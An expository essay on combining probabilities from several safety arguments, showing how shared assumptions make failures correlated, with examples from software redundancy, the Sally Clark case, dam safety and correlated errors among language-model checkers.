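Often a reader has the final probabilities from two reports but not the likelihood ratios. Both probabilities already include the starting probability, or prior, so multiplying them counts it twice, and dividing by it once corrects this. Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011) derived this method in *Combining probabilities* for astronomers who classify stars and quasars. They multiply the final probabilities, divide by the prior, and rescale so that the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1. With a prior of 1% and two final probabilities of 0.1%, the result is 0.1% × 0.1% ÷ 1% = 0.01%, and rescaling hardly changes it. With more reports, they divide by the prior one time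 fewer than the number of reports, so twice for three reports. Tammet and colleagues make the equivalent correction for odds by multiplying the two final odds and dividing by the starting odds.

A reader can't combine the final figures without knowing the prior. If both teams started from 0.2% and finished at 0.1%, each finding halved the probability, and the combined figure is about 1 in 2,000. If they started from 0.1%, neither finding changed the probability, and the combined figure is still 1 in 1,000. The method also requires both teams to have started from the same prior.

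This example differs from that of the two inspectors, whose separate proofs could never lower the bound below the smaller of their figures. Their proofs limited the contents of the urn regardless of what anyone learned later. Here, 0.1% is a degree of belief based on one finding, and learning the other is a reason to change it.

The requirement is independence given X and given not X, which is different from ordinary independence. Bailer-Jones and Smith imagine two students who sit different exams on a Monday morning. Both are rugby fans who are likely to do badly if there was a late match on Sunday night. Their results are not independent, because one bad result makes a match more likely, and therefore another bad result too. But if you already know whether there was a match, learning one student's result doesn't help you predict the other's. The two results can therefore count as separate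 evidence that a match took place.

The condition often fails when X, or not X, could be true in several ways. Suppose nine-tenths of the dangerous machines have a fault that both tests always detect, and the rest have a fault that neither test can detect. Each test alone still passes one dangerous machine in ten. But the second test rejects no machine that the first passed, so the probability stays at 0.1%.

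*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013) gives an example where multiplying understates the evidence. You have one of three urns, each equally likely. One contains equal numbers of black and white balls, another only white, and the third only black. To find out whether you have the mixed urn, you draw balls, putting each one back. A black ball has a probability of one half whether or not you have the mixed urn, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The same is true of a white ball. If you draw one of each, the product of the ratios is also 1, which would mean that you had learned nothing, even though you must have the mixed urn.

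The product fails because "not the mixed urn" covers two very different urns, and a white ball rules one of them out. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (2013) shows that when there are three or more possibilities, and the condition holds for each possibility and for its opposite, at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given possibility. The solution is to list the possibilities separately and multiply within each. The chance of a white ball followed by a black one is 1/4 with the mixed urn and zero with either of the others, which gives the right answer. For a catastrophe, this means working out how likely each finding would be under each way the catastrophe could happen, and then adding the results.

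### Finding out what a product assumes

Tammet and colleagues sort rules for combining probabilities by what the input numbers mean. A reader can test a product in the same way, by writing each factor as a full sentence that begins "the probability that" and includes its assumptions, then checking what the sentences describe.

- If they describe events that must all happen before the catastrophe can, the product is a chain of steps. Suppose that the earlier events have happened, and ask whether you would still accept the later figures.
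- If they describe arguments failing, check what risk remains when each argument is sound. Then suppose that the first argument has turned out to be wrong, and ask whether you would still give the second the same chance of failing.
- If they describe how likely a finding is with and without the catastrophe, the product combines evidence. Suppose you knew that the catastrophe was going to happen, and ask whether the first finding would change how strongly you expected the second. Then ask the same question supposing that it was not going to happen. The prior should appear only once.
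- If every sentence describes the catastrophe itself, don't multiply the figures as they stand. If they are bounds that hold whatever else turns out to be true, use the smallest. If they are final probabilities based on separate evidence, find out what prior they started from and divide it out.

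## What a shared assumption does to the product

Two events can be far from independent even when neither influences the other, because a small doubt about something they have in common is enough to make them so. When people multiply the bounds from two arguments, it is usually because they see no connection between them: the authors never met, they used different methods, and neither report cites the other.

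### An urn chosen by a hidden coin

Someone out of your sight tosses a weighted coin to choose between two urns, each holding 1,000 balls. You have a 99% chance of getting an urn with 1 bad ball and a 1% chance of getting an urn with 500. You draw a ball, put it back, stir, and draw again from the same urn. Each draw represents an argument, and a bad ball means that the argument fails. The toss determines whether the assumption that both arguments share is true (the first urn) or false (the second).

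If 100,000 people play, about 99,000 of them get the first urn, and 99 of those draw a bad ball on their first try. The other 1,000 get the second urn, and 500 of those draw a bad ball. That makes 599 people, so each draw, taken alone, is bad about 0.6% of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.0036%, or fewer than four people. But about 250 people draw two bad balls, because half of the 500 who drew one from the second urn draw another. The probability is 0.25%, about 70 times the product.

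A bad first ball is strong evidence that you have the second urn, since 500 of the 599 people who see one have that urn. The chance that your second ball is bad rises from 0.6% to about 42%. Like the two rugby fans' exam results, the draws are independent once you know the hidden cause (here, the urn) and dependent while you don't. A reader of two safety arguments likewise doesn't know whether their shared assumption holds.

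Software engineers ran into this problem when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping that one version would work where another failed. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity*, early practitioners used "independent" mainly to mean that the teams did not communicate. These practitioners seem to have assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

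### The squared mean plus the variance

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let t be the probability that an argument fails in a given state of the world. In the game, t is 0.001 with the first urn and 0.5 with the second. If two arguments have the same t and fail independently within each state, both fail with probability t² in that state. Since we don't know the state, we average over all of them, giving each state its probability as a weight:

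P(both fail) = mean of t²

Someone who multiplies the separate figures calculates the square of the mean instead. Write m for the mean of t. The variance of t is the average of (t − m)², which measures how much t differs from state to state. Multiplying out the bracket gives

variance of t = mean of t² − 2m × m + m² = mean of t² − m²

and therefore

P(both fail) = m² + variance of t

In the game, m² is 0.0036% and the variance is about 0.2465%, so nearly all of the joint failure probability comes from the variance, which the product leaves out. A variance is never negative, so under these conditions the product is never too high, and it is exact only if t is the same in every state.

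Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for separately written programs. In their version, the state of the world is the input that a program receives, and t is the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on that input. Some inputs are harder than others, so programs tend to fail on the same ones even if nobody copied anybody. (Later experiments on separately written programs found the same tendency.)

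Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the result with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, compared with a product of 25%. The error is small because 40% and 60% are not far apart. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini give an example with much greater variation. No program fails on the easiest input, which comes up 99% of the time, but between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each of the four rarer inputs. A program fails 0.58% of the time overall, and two programs both fail 0.37% of the time, whereas the product is 0.0034%. If one program has failed, the other has a 64% chance of failing too.

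Eckhardt and Lee point out that a low failure rate is not evidence of independence. Two arguments that almost never fail may still fail only in the same few states of the world.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs of arguments that people might have produced, so it may not hold for a particular pair. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs. If the two arguments have different chances of failing in each state, t1 and t2, the covariance of t1 and t2 replaces the variance. The covariance is negative if the second argument tends to be strong where the first is weak, and the product then overstates the chance that both fail. Software engineers try to make the covariance negative by having teams use different programming languages or methods.

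We also have to describe the states in enough detail that the arguments are independent within each one. For example, if both arguments use the same table of measurements, each state has to specify whether the table is accurate. Otherwise the formula won't account for all of the dependence between the arguments.

### A floor under the joint failure probability

In the worst case, a false assumption defeats every argument that relies on it. Suppose a shared assumption has a 0.1% chance of being false, and all the arguments fail if it is. If it is true, each argument fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that n arguments all fail is then

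0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01^n

A single argument fails about 1.1% of the time. The table compares the product of the arguments' separate failure probabilities with the actual probability that they all fail.

| Number of arguments | Product of the separate figures | Actual probability that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 91 | 1 in 91 |
| Two | about 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 909 |
| Three | about 1 in 750,000 | 1 in 999 |
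| Many | approaches zero | approaches 1 in 1,000 |

The second argument makes joint failure ten times less likely. The third barely helps, and no number of further arguments that share the assumption can bring the probability below 0.1%. If the third argument instead did not rely on the assumption, and failed 1% of the time independently of the other two, the probability that all three fail would be about 1 in 91,000, or 0.0011%.

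The chance that every argument fails can drop below the floor if an argument can still hold when the shared assumption is false. In the hidden-coin game, even the second urn gives a good ball half the time, so the chance that every draw is bad keeps falling with more draws. But after the first few, each draw only halves that chance, whereas it divides the product by 167.

Adding evidence to a single argument has a similar limit. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) considers software that shuts down a plant in an emergency. Engineers test it on 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. This gives them 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies, provided that the tests are representative of real ones. If there is a 1% chance that they are not, and we cautiously treat the claim as false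 in that case, the doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More testing can reduce the doubt that remains when the tests are representative, but not the doubt about whether they are.

This is a reason to add a second argument leg, meaning a separate line of argument for the same safety claim. In another of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, each leg gives 90% confidence if its assumptions are true, and each leg's assumptions have a 10% chance of being false. One leg alone gives 81% confidence. They cautiously give two good legs no more credit than one, so the second leg helps only when the first leg's assumptions are false. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, the chance that both are false is 1%, and confidence rises to 89.1%. If that chance is 5%, confidence is only 85.5%, and if the two sets are always false together, it stays at 81%.

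This can happen even when the legs have no stated premise in common. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect that engineers who found that their tests were unlike real use would also start to doubt that they had specified the software correctly. Both mistakes would suggest that they did not understand the system well. The legs therefore share the assumption that the engineers understand the system, even though it isn't a stated premise of either.

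### Why rare failures are so sensitive

Suppose each argument fails with probability p. If the failures were independent, both would happen with probability p², and if the arguments always failed together, both would happen with probability p. The correlation, r, says how far the true figure lies along the way from p² to p:

P(both fail) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Dividing by p² shows how many times larger this is than the product:

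1 + r × (1 − p)/p

When two arguments each fail with probability p = 1/2, a correlation of 0.1 between their failures makes joint failure only 10% more likely than the product p² implies. When p is 1%, the same correlation makes joint failure about 11 times as likely as the product, and when p is 0.1%, about 100 times. At p = 0.1%, even a correlation of 0.001 makes joint failure about twice as likely.

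A correlation of 0.1 sounds weak, but it doesn't take much to produce one. Suppose two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and both rely on a theory with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false. If the theory is false, both fail, and otherwise they fail independently. The theory accounts for only a tenth of each argument's chance of failing. The correlation is still about 0.1, and the chance of joint failure is about 1 in 10,000 instead of one in a million. (The beta-factor method in engineering starts from the fraction of failures that have a shared cause.)

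If p is small, a correlation of 0.1 means that the second argument has about a 10% chance of failing given that the first has failed. Anyone who would give the second argument at least a 10% chance of failing after learning that the first was wrong has to accept a joint failure probability at least a hundred times the product of the individual failure probabilities.

A correlation as small as 0.001 would also be hard to detect from a record of past arguments. If each argument has a 0.1% chance of failing, we would expect one joint failure in a million pairs under independence and two with this correlation. Those counts are too close to tell apart reliably.

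### Two deaths in one family

In November 1999 a jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, who had died suddenly 13 months apart. Sir Roy Meadow, an expert witness, had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. A cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome, is a baby's sudden death that remains unexplained after a full investigation.

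The figure came from a study of about 470,000 births in England. Its report classified families by whether anyone in the household smoked, whether nobody earned a wage, and whether the mother was under 27 and already had a child. For families with none of these risk factors, like the Clarks, the report gave a rate of 1 in 8,543. Squaring that rate gives 1 in 73 million.

In his expert statement *Sally Clark Appeal*, the statistician Philip Dawid explained that squaring 1 in 8,543 is right only if the second baby's risk stays the same after the first has died of cot death. But two brothers may share a danger in their genes or surroundings that nobody has measured, and the first death makes such a danger more likely, just as a bad first ball is evidence about the hidden urn. Dawid rejected independence as the natural default when nothing more is known, calling it "a very extreme and a priori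 unreasonable position". The Royal Statistical Society (2001) called the squaring invalid and warned that the error was probably very large and in one direction.

We can measure part of the effect. In *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)*, Campbell, Hall and colleagues (2008) used the same three risk factors to model a population in which the risk ranges from 1 in 8,543 for families with none to 1 in 214 for families with all three. They assumed that deaths are independent once the risk factors are known. For 100 million families with two babies each, squaring the average risk predicts about 48 double cot deaths. Their model predicts 102, because a family that has lost one baby is more likely to be high-risk.

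The Clarks were already in the lowest-risk group, so this doubling does not apply to them. Squaring the rate for that group would be correct if the three factors were the only ones that varied between families, but Campbell and colleagues suspect there are others. Among 6,373 families who had lost a baby, their model predicted about 14 second cot deaths, and 18 occurred. The excess is weak evidence for other factors, since it could easily be chance.

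*Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings* (Glinge, Rossetti and colleagues, 2023), a Danish study of more than 2.6 million births, provides stronger evidence. It found that siblings of babies who had died of cot death had about four times the usual risk, or 3.5 times after adjustment for the mother's age and education. The estimate rests on only eight deaths, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about two to seven. The researchers could not adjust for smoking. If a fourfold increase applied to the Clarks, the chance of two cot deaths would be about 1 in 18 million.

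The rate of 1 in 8,543 was uncertain. Using invented but plausible counts, Dawid roughly calculated that the true rate might be about three times as high. Squaring a rate also squares any error in it, so the higher rate gives about 1 in 9 million even if the deaths were unconnected.

In *Clark, R v* (2003), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results suggesting that the second baby might have died of an infection. The judges added that the statistical evidence would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal. They observed that if the figure of 1 in 73 million were right, the existing programme of extra care for families who have another baby after a cot death would be pointless.

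Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. Double murders of babies are also extremely rare, so the jury needed to know which of the two explanations was more likely. Dawid considered omitting this comparison a more serious mistake than the squaring.

### A century without nuclear war

The same mistake can also make a catastrophe look too likely. Forecasters have put the chance of nuclear war at around 1% a year, which gives a 99% chance of avoiding it each year. Multiplying the yearly 99% chances over a century gives a 37% chance of avoiding war throughout, and so a 63% chance of war.

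But 1% is a degree of belief about an unknown rate. Suppose the true rate is the same every year and is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which average 1%. At the lower rate, the chance of a century without war is about 90%, and at the higher rate it is about 15%. These average about 53%, so the chance of war is about 47%.

As with the urn of new technologies, each peaceful year is a reason to lower the estimate. Someone who started at 1% a year should have lowered their estimate to about 0.6% after 50 peaceful years.

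In both problems, the product underestimates the chance that all the outcomes are alike. It therefore understates the risk that two safety arguments both fail. Here it underestimates the chance that every year is peaceful, which overstates the risk of war. If 1% is the right average and the rate stays constant, 63% is a valid upper bound on that risk. The bound may fail if the rate could rise over the century, because a run of peaceful years would then be weaker evidence that later years will be peaceful.

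## How to look for assumptions the arguments share

Safety reports seldom list the assumptions they share, whereas the rules of the hidden-coin game include the coin, so a reader who wants to combine the reports has to search for those assumptions. One way is to list everything each argument needs, suppose each item false in turn, and see which arguments would fail together.

### Listing the premises

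The list has three main headings, one for each part of an argument: theory, model and calculations. Theory covers the laws and general beliefs that the argument takes for granted. Ord and colleagues include a field's accepted practice here, since a whole field can be wrong. Biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than 30 years, and any two arguments that used the figure shared a false premise. Model covers the measured values, the simplifications, and whatever the author chose to leave out. Calculations covers the steps that produce the final number.

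Reports seldom state the remaining premises, so readers need to find out where each number came from, because two teams who never met may have copied it from the same table. They also need to know what software and equipment did the calculations. Ord and colleagues mention a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip that affected three to five million processors in 1993, and a bug that remained in Java's standard search routine for nine years. A single data-processing mistake led to the retraction of five prominent papers on protein structure. Readers should also check that all the reports use "catastrophe" in the same sense.

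The next step is to check who wrote and reviewed each argument. A reviewer who approved two arguments may have missed the same kind of flaw in both. People tend to build models that give the answer they hope for, and authors with the same employer may hope for the same answer.

How the arguments reached you also matters. An agency might commission ten analyses and publish only the three that rule the catastrophe out. If the catastrophe is in fact possible, all three are unsound, even if they were written independently.

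### A grid for three arguments

As an invented example, take a town below a dam. The catastrophe is that the dam bursts and kills people in the town. Three teams each rule this out:

- Flood argument: 90 years of river readings show that the water will not rise above the level the wall was designed to hold.
- Strength argument: a computer simulation shows that the wall would hold even if the water rose three metres above that level.
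- Warning argument: sensors would detect movement in the wall hours before it burst, leaving time to empty the town.

The teams used different methods and never spoke to each other. The grid lists six premises. For each premise, it gives a reader's guess at the chance that the premise is false and shows what happens to each argument if it is.

| Premise | Chance it is false | Flood argument | Strength argument | Warning argument |
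|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory: future floods will be like past ones | 2% | fails | holds | holds |
| Data: the river gauge reads correctly | 1% | fails | holds | holds |
| Model: the simulation is right about how the wall behaves above its design level | 2% | holds | fails | holds |
| Calculation: the simulation program has no serious bug | 1% | holds | fails | holds |
| Model: people will leave promptly when the alarm sounds | 4% | holds | holds | fails |
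| Unstated: the builders followed the drawings | 1% | fails | fails | holds |

None of the reports states the premise in the last row. But the flood team took the wall's design level from the drawings, and the strength team took the wall's shape and materials from them. If the builders used weaker concrete than the drawings specify, the wall may not hold even at its design level, and the simulation modeled stronger concrete than the wall contains.

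If the six premises are independent and nothing else can go wrong, each argument fails about 4% of the time. The flood and strength arguments both fail in about 1.1% of cases, nearly always because of the builders, so all three arguments fail in about 1 in 2,300 cases. Multiplying the three failure rates would instead give 1 in 16,000. A reader who left out the last row would get 1 in 28,000.

Every argument in each row needs reconsidering, including those with no mention of the premise. Some answers will fall between "holds" and "fails". For instance, if there is a one in five chance that a wall of weak concrete would collapse too fast for an evacuation, the probability that all three arguments fail rises to about 1 in 425.

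The grid also shows when the arguments are about different catastrophes. A warning protects the people but not their houses. If the town council counts the loss of the town as a catastrophe, only the flood and strength arguments apply, and the probability that both fail is about 1 in 90.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, a paper on collider safety, points out that to establish a bound we need at least as much confidence in every hypothesis behind it. For example, if a bound of one in a million rests on a single argument, none of that argument's premises can have a one in a hundred chance of being false.

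### How often arguments turn out to be wrong

The percentages in the grid are invented. For real arguments, the record of published research gives a rough idea of what to expect.

Ord and colleagues began with the retraction rate, which they regarded as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it. Journals had retracted 6.3 of every 100,000 papers in a large medical database. A statistical model suggested that the retraction rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

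Recent raw rates are already in that range. In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that journals and conferences had retracted 0.12% of the papers published in 2021, and that the rate had been doubling every 5.6 years. In *Why Retractions Data Could Be A Powerful Tool For Cleaning Up Science*, Price (2025) quotes a *Nature* figure of 0.2% for articles published in 2022.

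Ord and colleagues reported that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest errors, but according to the *Nature* report, most are now for dishonesty or fraud. More people are also looking for flawed papers, so the rise in retractions doesn't show that careful researchers are making more mistakes.

Calculation errors are much more common than retractions. Ord and colleagues cite studies that found wrong doses in about 1% to 2% of the drugs given in hospitals, and flaws in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. They suggest a one in a thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. At that rate, an argument with 50 calculations has about a 5% chance of containing a mistake if nobody checks it.

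AI tools can now look for such mistakes in bulk. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker that found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published papers on AI, most often in mathematics and formulas. People examined 316 of the flagged problems and confirmed 263.

Many of these mistakes are too small to change a paper's conclusion. For a published argument that nobody else has checked, a failure probability between one in a thousand and a few in a hundred seems a reasonable starting estimate. But these rates are for single arguments and don't show whether separate arguments fail together. The best evidence on that comes from computer programs.

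### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Some engineers had separate teams write the same program and planned to let the versions vote on each answer. This method, called N-version programming, could be as reliable as they hoped only if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

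Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

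Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program written in Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one written in California failed on all of them, although the expected number of shared failures for that pair would be less than one if their failures were independent.

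Knight and Leveson traced some of these failures to their causes. Four programmers had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can cause errors when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one had overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Both mistakes came from parts of the problem that were hard for everybody, not from the specification. Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes this situation. None of the four programmers would have listed a premise such as "comparing cosines is as good as comparing angles", because none of them knew they were assuming it.

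Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the process was casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the final tests.

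Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the Los Angeles group had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed independently. Two programs can fail on the same input even when their faults look completely different. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which one of the critics had worked on. The study used a process close to the one the critics recommended, and its results were also inconsistent with independent failures.

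That seems to settle the main point, since nobody had shown that a better process would make failures independent. The complaint about size has more force. Knight and Leveson themselves had said that their result applied to one small program and might not extend to others. They also never claimed that voting was useless. (A later paper by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, whose second author was one of the critics, still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic".)

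*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. The study used five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs drew the wrong circle around three points.

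Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure each. Likewise, a second or third argument can be well worth having even if it reduces the chance of error far less than multiplying the arguments' error probabilities would suggest.

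### AI models as separate checkers

People increasingly ask several language models to check the same piece of work and treat their agreement as strong evidence. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, whereas the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3.

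If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges who would provide about as much information:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine independent models with the same individual accuracy.

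More accurate models may share a larger proportion of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even among models from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. If one was wrong, the chance that another was also wrong was therefore about 60%, instead of about 8%.

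The evidence on programming is more encouraging about strong models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve models for 224 problems and found that the strongest models had more distinctive patterns of failure. But majority voting gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. The programs' failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values, than on ordinary ones. This overlap is a problem for safety arguments, which usually have to deal with unusual conditions.

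If the same model has checked two of the arguments in a grid, the grid should include the premise that the model would have noticed a serious flaw. If that premise is false, both arguments may still hold, but each is as likely to fail as an unchecked argument. Using three similar models instead of one may lower the chance that the premise is false, but by much less than you would get by multiplying their separate error rates.

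### Making the arguments more independent

The best remedy depends on which premise the arguments share. Another team can catch an arithmetic mistake by repeating the calculation, preferably with different software, but if the theory is wrong they will reproduce the wrong answer. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend both replication and separate theories and models that lead to the same probability. For the dam, a second study of the same river readings would add little. A study of mud left by ancient floods would be more useful because it would not depend on the gauge.

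But both flood studies would still depend on the drawings. Even if better data removed all doubt about future floods and the gauge, the chance that all three arguments fail would drop only from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 2,500. Drilling into the wall to test the concrete would help far more. If that cut the doubt about the builders from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that all three fail would drop to about 1 in 13,000. Checking a shared premise directly is usually better than strengthening the arguments that depend on it.

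Superficial differences between checkers may help very little. Nogueira and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step or to be unconventional hardly changed which inputs its programs failed on, but switching to another model did help. Hossain and colleagues got the most independent information by adding five weaker, openly available models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of the three leading models from different companies, so a more independent panel is not always more accurate.

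Another approach is to assign people to attack the arguments. Kent proposes that one team make the case for safety while another tries to find flaws in it. He explains that ordinary scientific habits are not enough, because researchers often dismiss an idea that has at best a 1% chance of being right. Science would move much more slowly if they didn't, but a 1% chance of error is alarming when the question is whether an experiment could destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues suggest that the two teams take turns criticising each other's work.

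If several arguments are to be combined, the attacking team should look for the premise that, if false, would undermine the most arguments. A team that criticises each report separately may find many small flaws but miss the most important one.

The attackers can have blind spots too, particularly if they come from the same field as the authors. In their reply, Knight and Leveson describe a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest this is because the people who write the tests can easily make the same mistakes as the programmers. It therefore helps to include people with different training. For the dam, that might mean someone who has worked on building sites.

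### Premises that nobody lists

Even a careful search will miss an assumption that nobody has thought of. Missing premises are also harder to notice than false ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed to say. In one paper, the deleted text included a statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured.

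Unlike Litvak, who knew how many errors there were to find, someone searching for premises has to estimate the number. One way is to have two people search separately. Suppose one finds ten premises and the other finds eight, including four of the first person's ten. The second person found 40% of the first person's premises, so their eight may be about 40% of the total, which would make the total about 20. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both people tend to notice the obvious premises and miss the obscure ones, more than six remain.

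The grid therefore needs one more row, for a false premise that nobody has listed. Since we don't know what it is, the cautious choice is to assume it would make every argument fail. If a reader gives this row a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that all three arguments about the dam fail rises from 1 in 2,300 to about 1 in 700. Testing the concrete would lower that chance only to about 1 in 930.

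There is no reliable way to measure this probability, but a field's history gives some guidance because it shows how often experts have been surprised by something nobody had listed. The figure should be higher for a new technology than for a dam, since engineers have seen many dams fail and have learned what to look for. Whatever figure the reader chooses is a lower bound on the joint failure probability, as is the probability that a known shared assumption is false.

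## Bounds that hold whatever the dependence

A search for shared assumptions may miss some, so a reader may know roughly how often each argument fails without knowing how the failures are related. The individual failure probabilities still limit the probability that all the arguments fail, whatever that relationship is.

### The Fréchet bounds

Let a be the probability that argument one fails and b the probability that argument two fails. Joint failure happens only in cases where argument one fails, so it can't be more probable than a. For the same reason, it can't be more probable than b:

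P(both fail) ≤ the smaller of a and b

There is also a lower limit. Adding a and b counts the cases where both arguments fail twice, so

P(at least one fails) = a + b − P(both fail)

No probability is greater than 1, so P(both fail) must be at least a + b − 1. If that is negative, the lower limit is zero. These two limits are the Fréchet bounds, which Maurice Fréchet derived in 1935. (George Boole had reached the same rules in 1854.)

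For n arguments, the upper limit is the smallest of the separate failure probabilities. To get the lower limit, add up the probabilities that each argument is sound. The total is n minus the sum of the failure probabilities. The chance that at least one argument is sound can't exceed this total, because adding can only count some cases more than once. In all remaining cases every argument fails, so

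P(all fail) ≥ (sum of the failure probabilities) − (n − 1)

or zero if that is larger.

The lower limit is above zero only for weak arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example with two lines of evidence for the same claim, each deserving only 49% confidence. Each fails 51% of the time, so both fail between 2% and 51% of the time. If they were independent, both would fail 26% of the time.

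If two arguments each fail 0.1% of the time, the probability that both fail is between 0 and 0.1%. If the failures are independent, it is one in a million. Any amount of overlap between the failures is possible, so we can't narrow the range without more information.

A third argument lowers the upper limit only if it is more reliable than both of the others. Ten arguments that each fail 0.1% of the time have the same upper limit as one such argument.

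### Narrowing the range with one more fact

The most useful extra fact is an upper limit on the probability that the second argument fails when the first has failed. By the chain rule, multiplying this limit by the first argument's failure probability gives a new upper limit on the probability that both fail. The table shows the effect for two arguments that each fail 0.1% of the time.

| What the reader knows about the second argument when the first has failed | Range for the probability that both fail |
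|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 in 1,000 |
| It fails at most 10% of the time | 0 to 1 in 10,000 |
| It fails between 5% and 10% of the time | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| It fails no more often than usual | 0 to 1 in a million |

A reader may believe the last row without being sure of it. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, consider a plant with two safety systems, either of which can shut it down. Each fails in one emergency in 1,000, and an assessor is 90% confident that joint failure is no more likely than it would be under independence. In the other 10% of cases, the assessor assumes the worst, which is the Fréchet limit of one in 1,000. The result is

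0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001

or about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. If the plant then gets through 2,000 emergencies without a joint failure, the assessor can lower the figure to about 1 in 48,000.

Some engineers try to allow for dependence by exaggerating each failure rate before multiplying. Littlewood and Povyakalo met this reasoning in discussions about licensing a safety system that had to fail less than once in a million emergencies. The engineers claimed failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for its two parts, and believed these figures were pessimistic enough to justify multiplying them. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this uses caution about the failure rates to offset optimism about independence, without measuring either.

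Conservative failure rates for each part can compensate for dependence between them. Suppose both parts fail a tenth as often as claimed, the first once in 100,000 emergencies and the second once in 1,000. The chance of joint failure then stays at or below one in a million as long as the second part fails in no more than 10% of the emergencies in which the first fails, a hundred times its usual rate. If the first part fails as often as claimed, once in 10,000 emergencies, that limit falls to 1%.

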